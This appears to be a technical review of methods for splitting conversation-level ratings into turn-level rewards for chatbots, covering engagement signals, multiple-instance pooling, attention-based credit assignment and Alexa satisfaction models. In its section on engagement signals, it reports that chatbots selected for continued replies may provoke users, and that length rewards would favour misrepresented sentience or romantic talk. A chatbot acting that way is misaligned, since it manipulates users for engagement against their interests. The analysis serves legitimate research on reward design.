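*Predictive Engagement* (Ghazarian, Weischedel and colleagues, 2019) provides the clearest direct test of copying a conversation's score to its turns. It used conversations from ConvAI, a chatbot competition whose participants rated how engaging each whole conversation was, from 0 to 5. For the test, crowd workers rated 297 pairs of a message and its reply from 50 of these conversations, without seeing any earlier context. Five workers rated each pair.

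A conversation's overall score correlated at 0.85 with the average of its turn ratings, 0.72 with the maximum, and 0.49 with the minimum. When the researchers copied the overall score to each turn, the copied labels correlated at 0.60 with the workers' ratings of those turns. They judged this correlation high enough to copy the scores to 13,124 pairs and train a classifier on them.

A correlation of 0.60 means that the copied score accounts for about 36% of the variation in the turn ratings. All of that comes from differences between conversations, because every turn in a conversation gets the same copied score. So the result gives no evidence that copying can separate the better turns of a conversation from the worse ones. The sample may also make the method look better than it is. Half of the 50 conversations were between two people and half involved a chatbot, whereas in the full dataset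 only 526 of 4,750 were between people. If people are more engaging than the chatbots of 2017, that difference alone would produce a sizeable correlation.

On 300 replies written by people, the trained classifier's scores correlated at about 0.5 with human judgements of quality, compared with 0.14 for an existing measure of relevance. On 300 machine-written replies, many of them off-topic, the classifier's correlation was below 0.1. Ghazarian and colleagues had also fine-tuned the classifier on 300 turns that people had labelled directly, so these results don't show how well copied labels work by themselves.

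### Conversation length as the score

Companies that run social chatbots can label a conversation without asking the user anything, by measuring how long the user kept talking. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert et al., 2023) trained reward models for the app Chai on this signal. It labelled the last *K* responses of each conversation 0 and all earlier ones 1, on the assumption that the last responses had bored the user. With *K* = 1, the label records only whether the user replied.

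In the ticket conversation, *K* = 1 gives 1, 1 and 0 to responses (a), (b) and (c). With *K* = 2, response (b), which gives the correct refund rule, also gets 0 because the user left soon after receiving it. Irvine and colleagues preferred *K* = 2 to *K* = 1 in their tests, though their paper leaves the size of the gain as an unfilled "X%". *K* = 2 may be sensible for an entertainment app, but for an assistant that solves problems, it penalizes responses that solve the user's problem.

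The chatbot, which was not retrained, wrote four candidate responses each time, and the reward model picked one. In live tests, a reward model trained on 12 million responses made conversations about 51% longer than with the same chatbot alone. Each tenfold increase in training data added about 11 percentage points to the gain.

A 30-day test with new users compared three labels: whether the conversation continued, whether the user accepted the response without asking for another version, and whether both happened. The table shows the change relative to no reward model.

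| Label | Conversation length | Users still active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation continued | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| User did not ask for another version | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

Of the three labels, the one that lengthened conversations most was the worst at keeping users. A request for another version concerns one response, while a conversation can end for many reasons, such as the user having to leave.

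Other evidence suggests that conversation length is a poor substitute for a user's opinion. *Neural Generation Meets Real People* (2020), about a chatbot for Amazon's Alexa, found that ratings rose with the number of turns up to a point and then fell. *Learning from a Generative AI Predecessor* (2024) studied the chatbot Zo and found that users with very long sessions had fewer sessions.

In *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023) studied how a chatbot behaves when its responses are chosen for implicit signals from users. They used 3.1 million responses by BlenderBot, Meta's public chatbot. They first tried labels based on the rest of the conversation, such as whether the user wrote at least a certain number of further messages. Their classifiers stayed below 60% accuracy on these labels, so they switched to labels based on the user's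 next message. They then had the chatbot write 20 candidates for each response and chose the one with the highest predicted signal. Crowd workers compared the chosen responses with the original chatbot's in 100 cases per signal, and in another 100 for the signals that did well at first.

Choosing responses by whether the user would reply gave no improvement. The new responses won 32 of the 100 comparisons and lost 33. A language model also judged 200 responses per signal. It rated 24.5% of the new responses controversial, up from 17% for the original chatbot, and 12.5% unfriendly, up from 9%, though the rise in unfriendly responses amounts to only seven responses. Pang and colleagues suggest that the chatbot may have been provoking users into answering. Choosing by whether the next message would be joyful and at least five words long did better. These responses won 36.5% of 200 comparisons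 and lost 27%, and the share judged controversial fell to 8.5%.

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) shows which responses a length label could reward in today's chatbots. The study used a regression to predict how many messages would follow each message, given its content and position in the conversation. After the user or chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was more than twice as long on average. After the chatbot misrepresented its own sentience, it was over 50% longer. These are correlations, and users already absorbed in a conversation may prompt such messages. But a reward model trained on length would learn the correlations whatever their cause.

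### User signals in recent products

More recent systems at Meta rely less on conversation-level labels. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) starts from users' reactions to single responses, such as a heart or a thumbs-up. It uses a longer-term outcome only to choose which reaction to predict, and doesn't label individual responses with that outcome. Heart reactions correlated most strongly with whether a new user was still active in the second week, so the researchers trained the reward model to predict hearts.

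In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) describe 15 generations of chat models for characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. They trained classifiers to predict several user signals, including whether the user would continue the conversation within ten minutes. They found the signals noisy even after extensive filtering, so they made human comparisons of responses the main reward. They kept only continuation and thumbs-up, which they used to select examples for fine-tuning. Seven of the eight models they released to the public increased engagement in week-long tests, by up to 19.4% on their measure of engagement depth. Each release combined many changes, so these gains can't be credited to the user signals. Nie and colleagues say that how to use such signals effectively in reinforcement learning is still an open question.

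## Choosing how turns combine into a score: multiple-instance learning

*Multiple-instance learning* lets turns have different labels, whereas copying gives them all the same one. It assumes a rule for combining the turn labels into the conversation's score. The method suits problems where people label only groups. For example, a pathologist may record that a microscope slide contains a tumour without marking where, and a model must learn from many such slides which regions are cancerous. Researchers call the group a *bag* and its members *instances*, so here the conversation is the bag and its turns are the instances.

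A network reads each turn and outputs a value $p_t$ between 0 and 1, the estimated probability that the response was good. A *pooling function* combines these values into a prediction *P* for the whole conversation. If users label conversations only good or bad, training minimises

$$L=\begin{cases}-\log P & \text{if the label is good}\\ -\log(1-P) & \text{if the label is bad}\end{cases}$$

The turns have no labels, so training changes a turn's value only through its effect on *P*, which the loss depends on. The gradient measures this effect, and the pooling function determines how much of the gradient each turn receives.

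### What a bad label changes

Suppose a conversation has four responses, and the network currently gives them the values 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.9. The third response was a mistake and the fourth corrected it. The table shows what six pooling functions predict. The last column shows how fast the prediction changes with each turn's value. For attention, we assume weights of 0.1, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.1.

| Pooling function | Formula for *P* | Prediction | Effect of turns 1, 2, 3, 4 |
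|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | $\frac{1}{T}\sum_t p_t$ | 0.70 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 |
| Minimum | $\min_t p_t$ | 0.20 | 0, 0, 1, 0 |
| Noisy-or | $\prod_t p_t$ | 0.13 | 0.14, 0.16, 0.65, 0.14 |
| Maximum | $\max_t p_t$ | 0.90 | 1 for turn 1 or turn 4 (tied), 0 for the rest |
| Last turn | $p_T$ | 0.90 | 0, 0, 0, 1 |
| Attention | $\sum_t a_t p_t$ | 0.40 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.7, 0.1 |

If the user labels the conversation bad, the downward push on each turn is its effect multiplied by $1/(1-P)$.

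Taking the mean assumes that users judge a conversation by its average response. A bad label pushes all four values down with a strength of 0.83, so it lowers the values of the three good responses as much as that of the mistake. The network can learn to tell the good responses from the mistake only because similar good responses also occur in conversations with good labels.

Taking the minimum assumes that the worst response decides the score, so the whole push of 1.25 falls on the mistake. This is correct here only because the network had already given the mistake the lowest value. If it had wrongly given the second response the lowest value, the bad label would have lowered that response's value further and left the mistake's value unchanged.

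Noisy-or assumes that each response has its own independent chance of spoiling the conversation and that one spoiled response is enough. The chance that response *t* spoils it is $1-p_t$, so the chance that none does is the product of the values. A bad label pushes the four turns down by 0.17, 0.19, 0.74 and 0.17, which spreads some blame but puts most of it on the mistake. A good label works differently, because the loss becomes

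$$-\log P=-\sum_t \log p_t$$

For a good conversation, this is the loss we would get by copying the label "good" to every turn. So noisy-or divides the blame among turns only when the conversation is bad. If the user had forgiven the mistake and the conversation were labeled good, training would raise the value of the turn that contains the mistake. The rule also predicts that longer conversations go worse, even when their responses are equally good. Ten responses worth 0.9 each give a prediction of 0.35.

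Maximum pooling gives the conversation the score of its best response. This is plausible for a user who came for one answer and ignored the rest, but neither a good nor a bad label changes the value assigned to the mistake. Last-turn pooling uses the score of the final response, on the assumption that users judge by the ending, so the bad label lowers only the value of the response that corrected the mistake.

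Attention pooling does not fix in advance which turns matter. The network outputs a second number $\omega_t$ for each turn and converts these numbers into weights that sum to one:

$$a_t=\frac{e^{\omega_t}}{\sum_j e^{\omega_j}}$$

A label now changes the weights as well as the values, since the derivative of the prediction with respect to $\omega_t$ is $a_t(p_t-P)$. In the example, this is negative for the mistake and positive for the other three turns, so a good label would raise the mistake's value and lower its weight. The network can therefore fit the good label by treating the mistake as either a good response or an unimportant one, and the label does not determine which is right.

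### From turn values to rewards

Whole-conversation training needs turn rewards that sum to the score, up to a constant. The turn values do this, after rescaling, only when they are pooled with the mean. One way to get such rewards with other pooling methods is to reward response *t* with the pooled score of the first *t* turns minus that of the first *t* − 1 turns.

With the minimum, and a starting value of 1 for an empty conversation, the four rewards are −0.1, −0.1, −0.6 and 0. The correction gets 0 because no later response can raise a minimum, so the policy has no incentive to repair its mistakes. With noisy-or, the rewards are −0.10, −0.18, −0.58 and −0.01. Even a good response gets a small negative reward, so the policy can get a higher total reward by ending the conversation early. With the mean, the correction raises the average from 0.63 to 0.70, so its reward is 0.07.

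One-response training can use the values $p_t$ directly as rewards, so the correction gets 0.9. But these values estimate how good each response was, not how it changed the expected score, so a clarifying question might get a middling value no matter how much it helped the next answer.

### How users' ratings of turns and conversations relate

The choice of pooling function depends partly on how users judge conversations, which can be measured. In the engagement study by Ghazarian and colleagues, the conversation score followed the average turn rating more closely than the maximum or minimum.

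Chu, Ai and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Better Understanding of User Satisfaction in Open-Domain Conversational Search*, had 51 users bring their own questions to a search assistant played by 25 people who looked up answers online. After each of the 1,131 conversations, the user rated every response and then the whole conversation, from 0 to 4. The researchers paired conversations by the same user, one rated 3 or 4 and the other 2 or less, and tried to predict from the turn ratings which one the user had rated higher.

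A plain average of the user's own turn ratings picked the right conversation 86.6% of the time, and weighting the turns by position raised this to 87.8%. A separate analysis found that predictions improved when earlier turns counted for more. This is evidence against last-turn pooling, although position weighting added only about one percentage point. When outside annotators' turn ratings replaced the users' own, the plain average was right only 66.5% of the time, and position weighting raised this to 68.0%. In this dataset, errors in the turn values reduced accuracy far more than the choice between these two ways of combining them.

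The study's design favours averaging in ways that have little to do with how people naturally judge conversations. Users rated the turns immediately before the whole conversation, and Chu and colleagues suspect that they based the conversation rating on their turn ratings. The conversations also had only about three responses each, which leaves little room for one turn to outweigh the others. Chu and colleagues did not test whether the lowest turn rating predicts the conversation rating better than the average does.

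They did find that satisfying conversations were longer, with 3.15 responses on average against 2.62 for unsatisfying ones. This is the opposite of what noisy-or implies, and they suggest that good answers encourage users to keep asking. They then built a model in which a user continues only while still patient and not yet satisfied:

$$P(\text{continue after turn } t)=\text{patience}_t\times(1-\text{satisfaction}_t)$$

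With the outside annotators' turn ratings, this model picked the better conversation 70.1% of the time, compared with 64.6% for the baseline, which weighted all turns equally. With the users' own turn ratings, it did not improve significantly on the baseline.

### Adding up changes in satisfaction

An online shop can use turn-level satisfaction scores to transfer unhappy customers to human staff before they give up. In *Turn-Level User Satisfaction Estimation in E-commerce Customer Service*, Liang, Takanobu and colleagues (2021) trained a model to estimate these scores from 1,294 conversations, of which customers had labelled 840 satisfying and 454 dissatisfying. Unlike the joint model of Bodigutla, Tiwari and colleagues, which also learns from turn labels, this model was trained without them.

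After each turn, a recurrent network, the estimator, outputs a positive or negative change in satisfaction. The sum of the changes so far is the customer's current satisfaction. For training, the researchers drew one satisfying and one dissatisfying conversation at a time. The estimator got a reward of 1 if the satisfying conversation had the higher final sum and −1 otherwise. They trained it with REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning algorithm, treating the numbers it assigns to the turns as its actions. The chat system did not change.

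On complete conversations, the estimator scored a random satisfying conversation above a random dissatisfying one 85.9% of the time. The researchers also stopped some turns before the end and tested whether the sum at that point predicted the final label. The estimator predicted the label better than two networks trained on complete conversations, and its lead grew as they stopped earlier. Copying the conversation's label to each partial conversation helped the two networks, but they still did worse than the estimator. The test set was small, with about 190 conversations (15% of the data).

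These tests check whether the running total predicts how a conversation will end, but not whether each turn's change is right, because nobody rated the turns. The training signal depends only on the final sums, so an estimator that assigned the entire score to the last turn would have received the same reward. The early predictions show that the network did not do this, but nothing in training prevented it.

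Some of the estimator's accuracy probably comes from inputs that reflect how difficult the request is. When Liang and colleagues removed one input at a time, accuracy fell furthest without the customer's intent (to 0.783) and without the number of other customers who had asked the same question that month (to 0.791). It fell less without the text of the messages (to 0.826). The frequency of a question describes the customer's problem, not how well the system responded. This is harmless when the estimator is used to transfer customers to staff, since a customer with a hard problem may well need a person. Used as a reward, the estimator would be confounded in the same way as copied labels.

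### Turns whose value depends on earlier turns

The simplest pooling models score each instance separately, but a response's worth often depends on what came before. Early, Bewley and colleagues (2022), in *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning*, addressed this for simulated agents. They treated each episode as a bag of steps and let the reward of a step depend on a hidden memory *h*, which the model updates as it reads the episode:

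$$G=\sum_t R(s_t,a_t,h_{t+1}),\qquad h_{t+1}=\delta(h_t,s_t,a_t)$$

Here *G* is the score of the episode, *R* is the reward of a step, and δ is the rule that updates the memory. The memory may represent a fact about the environment or the state of mind of the person judging the episode, such as annoyance left over from an earlier step.

In one of their five tasks, an agent earns points for standing in a treasure zone, but only if it has first collected a key. The agent's position doesn't show whether it has the key, so a model that scores each position separately cannot predict the reward. The labels came from a formula, so the researchers could compare the inferred step rewards with the true ones. The table gives the mean squared errors on the key task, averaged over ten runs.

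| Model | Error in episode scores | Error in step rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Scores each step separately | 7.764 | 0.011 |
| Memory, scores the whole episode | 0.360 | 0.010 |
| Memory, scores each step and sums | 0.488 | 0.002 |
| The same, with direct access to the current step | 0.391 | 0.001 |

The second model was the best at predicting episode scores, but its step rewards were about as bad as those of the model without memory. It was trained to score only finished episodes. The researchers calculated each step's reward as the change in the model's predicted score when that step was added to the episode so far. Predictions for unfinished episodes had never affected the training loss, so training did not correct their errors. The last two models had to produce the score by adding up step rewards, and those rewards were five to ten times more accurate.

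Early and colleagues then trained agents on the inferred rewards and scored them with the true ones. Agents trained with the last model came closest to those trained with the true rewards and the true hidden facts, and beat them on two of the five tasks. The models also tolerated label noise. When the researchers swapped labels between episodes, at least 30% of the labels generally had to be wrong before the last model did as badly as the model without memory did with clean labels.

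In these tasks the score was a sum of step rewards, and the researchers limited the model's memory to two numbers because they knew in advance that two were enough. This limit restricts how the model can split a score across steps. Conditions are less favourable for conversation scores. Nobody knows how many numbers would describe a user's state of mind during a conversation, and the reward models used for chat read the whole history, so they lack this restriction.

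### When the last turn contains the whole conversation

Most pooling methods assume that the instances in a bag are separate objects, such as regions of a slide. But each turn includes the conversation up to that point, so a network can predict the score from the last turn alone and give the others any values that don't change the prediction.

In *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026) observed this collapse in a related problem. They trained a network to find the first error in a language model's solution to a maths problem, with only the correctness of the final answer as the label. Each instance was the solution up to a certain step, and the network estimated the probability that it already contained an error. They pooled by taking the maximum of these probabilities, which is the minimum rule stated in terms of errors. On solutions with wrong answers, the network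 gave error probabilities near zero at every step except around the last, where they rose sharply. Its ability to locate errors first improved during training and then collapsed. They warn that attention pooling can fail in the same way, by putting all its weight on the last instance.

Their remedy is a weighted sum in which instances with higher error probabilities get more weight. With $e_t$ for the error probability of instance *t* and α for a setting called the temperature, the prediction is

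$$\sum_t w_t e_t,\qquad w_t=\frac{e^{\,e_t/\alpha}}{\sum_j e^{\,e_j/\alpha}}$$

A very high temperature gives the mean and a very low one gives the maximum. In the four-turn example, where the error probabilities are 0.1, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.1, the predicted probability of a bad conversation is 0.30 with the mean, 0.40 at α = 1, 0.74 at α = 0.2 and 0.80 with the maximum.

The weights discourage the collapse if the temperature α is high enough. Suppose a network gives the last of four turns an error probability of 1 and the others 0. At α = 1 the prediction is only 0.48, so a bad label still raises the error probabilities of the earlier turns. At α = 0.2 the prediction is already 0.98, and this effect almost disappears. But a high temperature also raises the error probabilities of correct steps that come before a mistake.

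The weights also cause a problem during training. At α = 0.2, labeling the example bad would raise the third turn's error probability and lower those of the other three, because these changes shift more weight to the third turn. If the network initially picked the wrong turn, training would reinforce that choice. Jia and colleagues therefore treat the weights as fixed when they compute the gradient. In a controlled comparison, this raised the average F1 score for finding the first error from 62.5 to 64.3 out of 100. The F1 score combines accuracy on flawed solutions, where the model must find the first wrong step, with accuracy on correct ones.

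With final answers as labels, the method averaged 40.2 with a seven-billion-parameter network, against 38.1 for the best competing method. With a smaller network, it averaged 37.6 against 30.9. These scores are modest, and on the hardest set of problems the larger network found the first error in only 11% of the flawed solutions. The score of 64.3 comes from a separate experiment with a different network and cleaner labels, which marked a solution as bad exactly when human annotators had found an error in it. In that experiment, the method came close to a network trained on labels for every step.

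### Mistakes that a later turn can repair

Jia and colleagues also prove that, at a low enough temperature, only the true instance labels minimise the expected loss. With additive scores, many splits fit equally well, but this proof relies on much stronger assumptions. One is that a bag is bad exactly when it contains a bad instance. Another is that there is a limit to how much more often any group of good instances can occur in bad bags than in good ones. For conversations, the second assumption means that every conversation that is still going well must have at least some minimum chance of ending well.

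The first assumption suits a mathematical proof written without revisions. If step 3 is false, whatever follows from it is unsupported, and every longer version of the solution still contains the error. But a user can forgive a mistake that the assistant corrects. Suppose the assistant states the wrong refund rule, the user objects, the assistant gives the right rule, and the user rates the conversation good. Under the weakest-link assumption, a good label means that no turn contained an error, so the network is trained to treat the wrong rule as acceptable. If the user instead rates the conversation bad because of the wasted time, the conversation counts as spoiled from the mistake onwards, and the correct reply gets no credit for the repair.

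Jia and colleagues acknowledge that language models sometimes correct themselves partway through a solution, which breaks the assumption. They sketch an extension that removes the retracted steps and judges only the remaining reasoning. Deleting a false start doesn't harm a mathematical argument, but in a conversation the user may already have acted on the wrong refund rule, or merely been annoyed by it. Removing the retracted response from the transcript would then remove part of what the user rated.

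Jia and colleagues also have a different aim from one-response training. They want to find errors, so they criticise methods that score a step by how often solutions continued from it succeed, since such a score reflects later steps as well as the step's own correctness. One-response training, however, needs the reward to include a response's effects on what follows.

### Attention weights as rewards

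Nearly every modern language model also uses attention, which suggests a way to split a score without training anything new. For each *token* (a word or piece of a word), the network computes weights that determine how much it draws on each earlier token. A reward model that reads a whole text and outputs one number therefore also computes weights over the text.

Chan, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, used these weights to divide the reward of a single response among its tokens. They took the weights from the reward model's last layer, averaged them over the parallel attention units in that layer, and rescaled them to sum to one over the tokens that the policy had written. Token *t* then receives

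$$\hat r_t=\alpha_t\, r_C$$

where $r_C$ is the reward of the finished response and $\alpha_t$ the token's weight. To apply the idea to turns, we would add up the weights of the tokens in each response. If the three responses in the ticket conversation had total weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, a score of 9 would become 1.8, 4.5 and 2.7.

The researchers compared three ways of delivering the reward on three tasks. The table shows the average reward during training, so it reflects both learning speed and the final result.

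| Task | All at the end | Equal shares | Attention shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing positive film reviews | 7.21 | 6.60 | 8.32 |
| Summarising online posts | 9.03 | 9.03 | 9.18 |
| Answering one user message | 5.78 | 6.44 | 6.55 |

On film reviews, training with attention shares matched the best result of ordinary training in fewer than half the steps. On user messages, equal shares gave about 86% of the improvement, so most of the benefit came from spreading the reward over the response and little from knowing which tokens mattered. An automated judge preferred the attention-trained model's answers 69% of the time over those of the model that received all the reward at the end, but Chan and colleagues report no such comparison with equal shares.

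They also argue that the method leaves the best policy unchanged because it is a form of potential-based shaping. Their potential includes the reward of the finished text, which doesn't exist while the policy is still writing. They therefore assume that the policy completes any partial text in only one way, but that completion changes as training changes the policy. A simpler argument is that the shares sum to the original reward, so each text's total is unchanged. But standard algorithms credit a token only with the rewards from its own position onwards, which is safe when later tokens can't change earlier rewards. Here a later token can change both the final reward and the earlier tokens' shares, so the updates may not follow the original objective exactly.

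Attention weights are never negative, so every share has the same sign as the whole score. Chan and colleagues list this as a limitation within one response, and it would matter more across a conversation. If the user gave a 9 despite one muddled reply, and the reward model's attention fell mostly on that reply, it would get the largest reward. Attention pooling avoids this by multiplying each weight by a separate turn value, which can be low. *Hindsight PRIORs for Reward Learning from Human Preferences* (2024), which learns rewards from people's comparisons of whole episodes, also separates importance from value. It uses the attention of a network that predicts future states to redistribute the predicted return among the steps, then penalizes learned rewards that stray from the result. The comparisons still shape the rewards, with attention only as a guide.

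### Whether attention shows what influenced the score

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, questioned whether attention weights show even what influenced the network's own output. Across a range of language tasks, the weights were frequently uncorrelated with gradient-based measures of importance, which record how much the output changes when an input changes slightly. They also found very different sets of weights that led to equivalent predictions. If two sets of weights give the same score, there is no more reason to split it among turns by one set than by the other.

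Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019) that the alternative weights did not come from a working model. Jain and Wallace had adjusted each weight independently of the parameters that compute it, whereas a trained network has to compute its weights from the text. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention can be one valid explanation without being the only one. That is a fair defence of attention as a way to understand a network, but it helps less with rewards, because training needs one number for each turn and two valid explanations could lead to two different policies.

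Later work gives some support to each position. *Attention, please! A survey of Neural Attention Models in Deep Learning* (2021) describes experiments by Vashishth and colleagues in which attention weights correlated with measures of importance, but cautions that the evidence covers few network designs and a limited set of language tasks. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) cites a review that found the answer depends heavily on the task. *Order in the Court* (2021), a comparison of explanation methods, cites Bastings and Filippova, who ask why anyone should rely on attention when methods designed to measure importance already exist. For turns, the most direct such method is to remove one and see how the predicted score changes.

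Even weights that perfectly reflected the reward model's reasoning would only show which text the model used to predict the score. In the ticket conversation, an accurate model may rely heavily on the user's thanks and the sign-off that follows, for the same reason that copied labels overrate farewells. Chan and colleagues' rescaling would exclude the user's words but not the sign-off.

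## Estimating turn satisfaction in voice assistants from dialogue ratings

Before chat assistants became common, companies that ran voice assistants already had to trace conversation ratings back to single responses. A user may ask Amazon's Alexa for film times, two tickets and a taxi, and then rate the whole conversation 2 out of 5. The engineers need to know which response failed, but the assistant never learns for certain what the user wanted. Amazon's researchers mostly paid experts to label single turns and combined those labels with the users' ratings. Others tried to avoid turn labels by using what the user said next or an assumption about how users lose patience.

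### Expert labels for single responses

*Domain-Independent turn-level Dialogue Quality Evaluation via User Satisfaction Estimation* (Bodigutla, Wang and colleagues, 2019) introduced Response Quality, the five-point scheme used for the 30,500 expert turn ratings mentioned earlier. Annotators see the whole conversation, including what the user did next, and are instructed to use it, so a rephrased request or a sign of frustration counts against the response before it.

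Under the older scheme, called Interaction Quality, a low rating may reflect a failure several turns earlier. Annotators also had to mark where the user moved on to an unrelated request, and they rarely agreed on the place (Cohen's kappa was 0.16, with 0 meaning chance agreement and 1 perfect agreement). This may partly explain why the older scheme did so badly on conversations that moved between topics.

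The correlation of 0.76 between the experts' ratings and users' own ratings of the same responses comes from eight people doing tasks the researchers set. It is good evidence that experts can tell how satisfied a person was with one response, at least in short practical tasks. It doesn't show how much a failed response lowers the rating of the whole conversation.

Bodigutla and colleagues then trained models to predict the expert ratings. The best was gradient boosting, which adds up the predictions of many small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of those before it. Its inputs included the speech recogniser's confidence, the similarity between a request and the next one, the popularity of the topic, and whether the response contained an apology such as "sorry, I don't know how to do that". Its predictions correlated with the experts' ratings at about 0.79 on familiar kinds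 of task and at 0.67 on a new application. Without the apology feature, the correlation on the new application fell to 0.50.

On single requests, removing topic popularity lowered the correlation most, from 0.80 to 0.74. Popularity describes the request rather than the response, so a reward based on it would be confounded in the same way as the customer-service estimator.

### Predicting the conversation rating from turn ratings

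The same team tested whether predicted turn ratings help predict how users rate a whole conversation. Ten people, five of them new to Alexa, worked through 40 multi-turn goals and gave the 1,042 conversation ratings. The researchers trained four kinds of model on features of the conversation, with and without its average predicted turn rating. The table shows how often each model correctly classified a conversation as satisfactory (3 or more) or not.

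| Model | Without turn ratings | With average turn rating |
|---|---|---|
| Lasso (a linear model) | 73% | 78% |
| Decision tree | 64% | 73% |
| Random forest | 67% | 71% |
| Gradient boosting | 68% | 79% |

All four models improved with turn ratings, and gradient boosting gained the most, rising from 68% to 79%. But the test set held only about 104 conversations, so that gain amounts to about 11 of them. The 95% intervals, 63–73% and 72–86%, overlap slightly. The best model with turn ratings beat the best one without them, the linear model at 73%, by six points. The correlation between gradient boosting's predictions and the users' exact ratings rose only from 0.58 to 0.60.

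### The joint model of 2020

A plain average of turn ratings doesn't reflect some failures. In an example from Bodigutla and colleagues, a user asks for a taxi to work. The system asks for a time and then offers a ride at eight for $50, and each of these responses gets a 5. The user says to cancel, but the system confirms the booking and charges the card, and this response gets a 1. The turn ratings average 3.7, but the conversation deserves its overall rating of 1.

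Their 2020 model learns to rate the turns and the conversation together, and to weigh the turns unequally. It works as follows.

1. The model turns each request and response into a list of 512 numbers that represents its meaning, using an existing sentence encoder. It adds 15 simpler features, such as the recogniser's confidence, whether the user interrupted, and the seconds before the next request.
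2. A BiLSTM, a pair of recurrent networks, reads these inputs, one network from the first turn to the last and the other in reverse. Its summary of each turn can therefore reflect what came before and after.
3. From each summary, the model predicts the expert's rating of the turn, $\hat q_t$.
4. Attention gives each predicted rating a weight $a_t$, and the weights sum to one.
5. A final layer *g* predicts the user's rating from the weighted sum and from $h_T$, the network's summary of the conversation:

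$$\hat R=g\Big(h_T,\;\sum_{t=1}^{T}a_t\,\hat q_t\Big)$$

Because $h_T$ goes directly into the last step, the prediction depends on more than the weighted turn ratings. We therefore can't treat the products $a_t\hat q_t$ as an additive decomposition of the user's rating.

Training has to balance two errors, $L_{\text{turn}}$ on the expert ratings and $L_{\text{conv}}$ on the users' ratings. Users' ratings are noisier, so the model learns how much to trust each kind of label by minimising

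$$\frac{L_{\text{turn}}}{2\sigma_{\text{turn}}^2}+\frac{L_{\text{conv}}}{2\sigma_{\text{conv}}^2}+\log\sigma_{\text{turn}}+\log\sigma_{\text{conv}}$$

Each σ stands for the noise in one kind of label. A larger σ reduces the weight of the corresponding error, and the logarithm keeps σ from growing without limit. For a fixed error *L*, the loss is lowest when $\sigma^2=L$, so labels that the model predicts badly get less weight. The learned $\sigma_{\text{conv}}^2$ was 1.2 times $\sigma_{\text{turn}}^2$, so an error on a user's rating counted about 17% less than an equal error on an expert's.

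The dataset contained 3,129 conversations with 20,167 turns, covering 28 kinds of task. The conversations came from two dialogue systems, one a conventional chain of separate components and the other a single neural network. The table shows how well several models predicted the users' ratings on the combined test set of about 300 conversations.

| Model | Turn labels? | Correlation with users' ratings |
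|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM with attention, simple features only | No | 0.43 ± 0.08 |
| BiLSTM with attention and sentence encodings | No | 0.59 ± 0.06 |
| Gradient boosting with average predicted turn rating | Yes | 0.63 ± 0.06 |
| BiLSTM with sentence encodings, no attention | No | 0.66 ± 0.06 |
| Joint model | Yes | 0.70 ± 0.06 |

The paper's headline gain of 27 points is over the weakest model in the table. The BiLSTM is the best comparison for testing the value of turn labels, because it takes the same inputs as the joint model but uses no expert ratings. It scored 0.66, and its interval overlaps heavily with the joint model's. On the neural system alone, with 96 test conversations, the joint model scored 0.65 and gradient boosting scored 0.70, a difference Bodigutla and colleagues call inconclusive. Turn labels may help predict how users will rate a conversation, but the evidence is weak.

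The learned weights were also close to equal. In a 12-turn conversation from the paper, they run from 0.073 to 0.090, where equal weights would be 0.083. The failed turns get the larger weights, as the researchers hoped, but this only lowers the average of the predicted turn ratings from 2.65 to 2.54. If the failed taxi cancellation got 1.2 times the weight of each of the other two turns, about the spread in the paper's examples, the weighted average would still be 3.5. The cancellation would need three quarters of the total weight to bring the average down to 2. In such cases, the prediction has to come from the summary of the whole conversation, which doesn't show an engineer which turn was at fault.

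### What the turn labels settle

With conversation ratings alone, a network can raise one turn's value and lower another's without changing its predicted conversation ratings. Expert turn labels prevent this because such a shift would increase the error on turns. The joint model therefore identifies a specific response as the failure. A related turn-level model, an LSTM that reads a conversation only forwards, reached a correlation of 0.76 with the experts' ratings on the two systems.

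This answer comes from the experts' judgement rather than the users' conversation ratings, so it is faithful in the sense of agreeing with human judges, not in the causal sense. The attention weights could add information from those ratings about how much each turn mattered, but nearly equal weights add little.

Labels for 20,000 turns are also expensive, and each new type of task requires new ones. *What Went Wrong?* (2021) instead scores the quality of each utterance using only conversation ratings. Its neural model learns explicit relationships between utterance features and conversation quality. Using a limited set of features restricts the possible splits, just as sorting responses into types does.

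### How noisy users' own ratings are

Evidence from Alexa's social chatbots suggests that users' ratings reflect much that an expert can't see in the transcript. In *What is wrong with you?*, Ghazarian, Hedayatnia and colleagues (2022) collected conversations that users had rated from 1 to 5. An experienced annotator marked each response as appropriate or not and also rated each conversation. The researchers averaged the appropriateness marks and the user's turn-by-turn sentiment over each conversation, then compared both averages with both ratings. A model judged sentiment from the user's words and tone of voice.

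| Average over the turns | Correlation with annotator's rating | Correlation with user's own rating |
|---|---|---|
| Annotator's labels of responses | 0.50 | 0.16 |
| Sentiment of the user's utterances | 0.48 | 0.38 |

The average of the annotators' turn labels correlates at only 0.16 with the users' ratings, so it explains less than 3% of their variation. Ghazarian and colleagues suggest several possible reasons, including that people use rating scales inconsistently, that users may forget the early part of a spoken conversation, and that annotators who read a transcript miss the tone of voice. In the film-chat study, experts also often disagreed with users about which of two conversations was better. Together, these results suggest that casual ratings of social chat are a poor guide to the quality of single responses. If a model with mean pooling fitted such users' ratings perfectly, its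 average turn value for each conversation would equal the user's rating, and would therefore also correlate at only 0.16 with the annotators' average.

Ratings can be much more predictable, as in the 2020 study, where the correlation was 0.70. Its participants were mostly trying to complete tasks such as booking a table, so success and failure were easier to see. Some users were still lenient. In one example, the assistant failed to book a restaurant and suggested no alternative, yet the user rated the conversation 4, while the joint model predicted 2.3.

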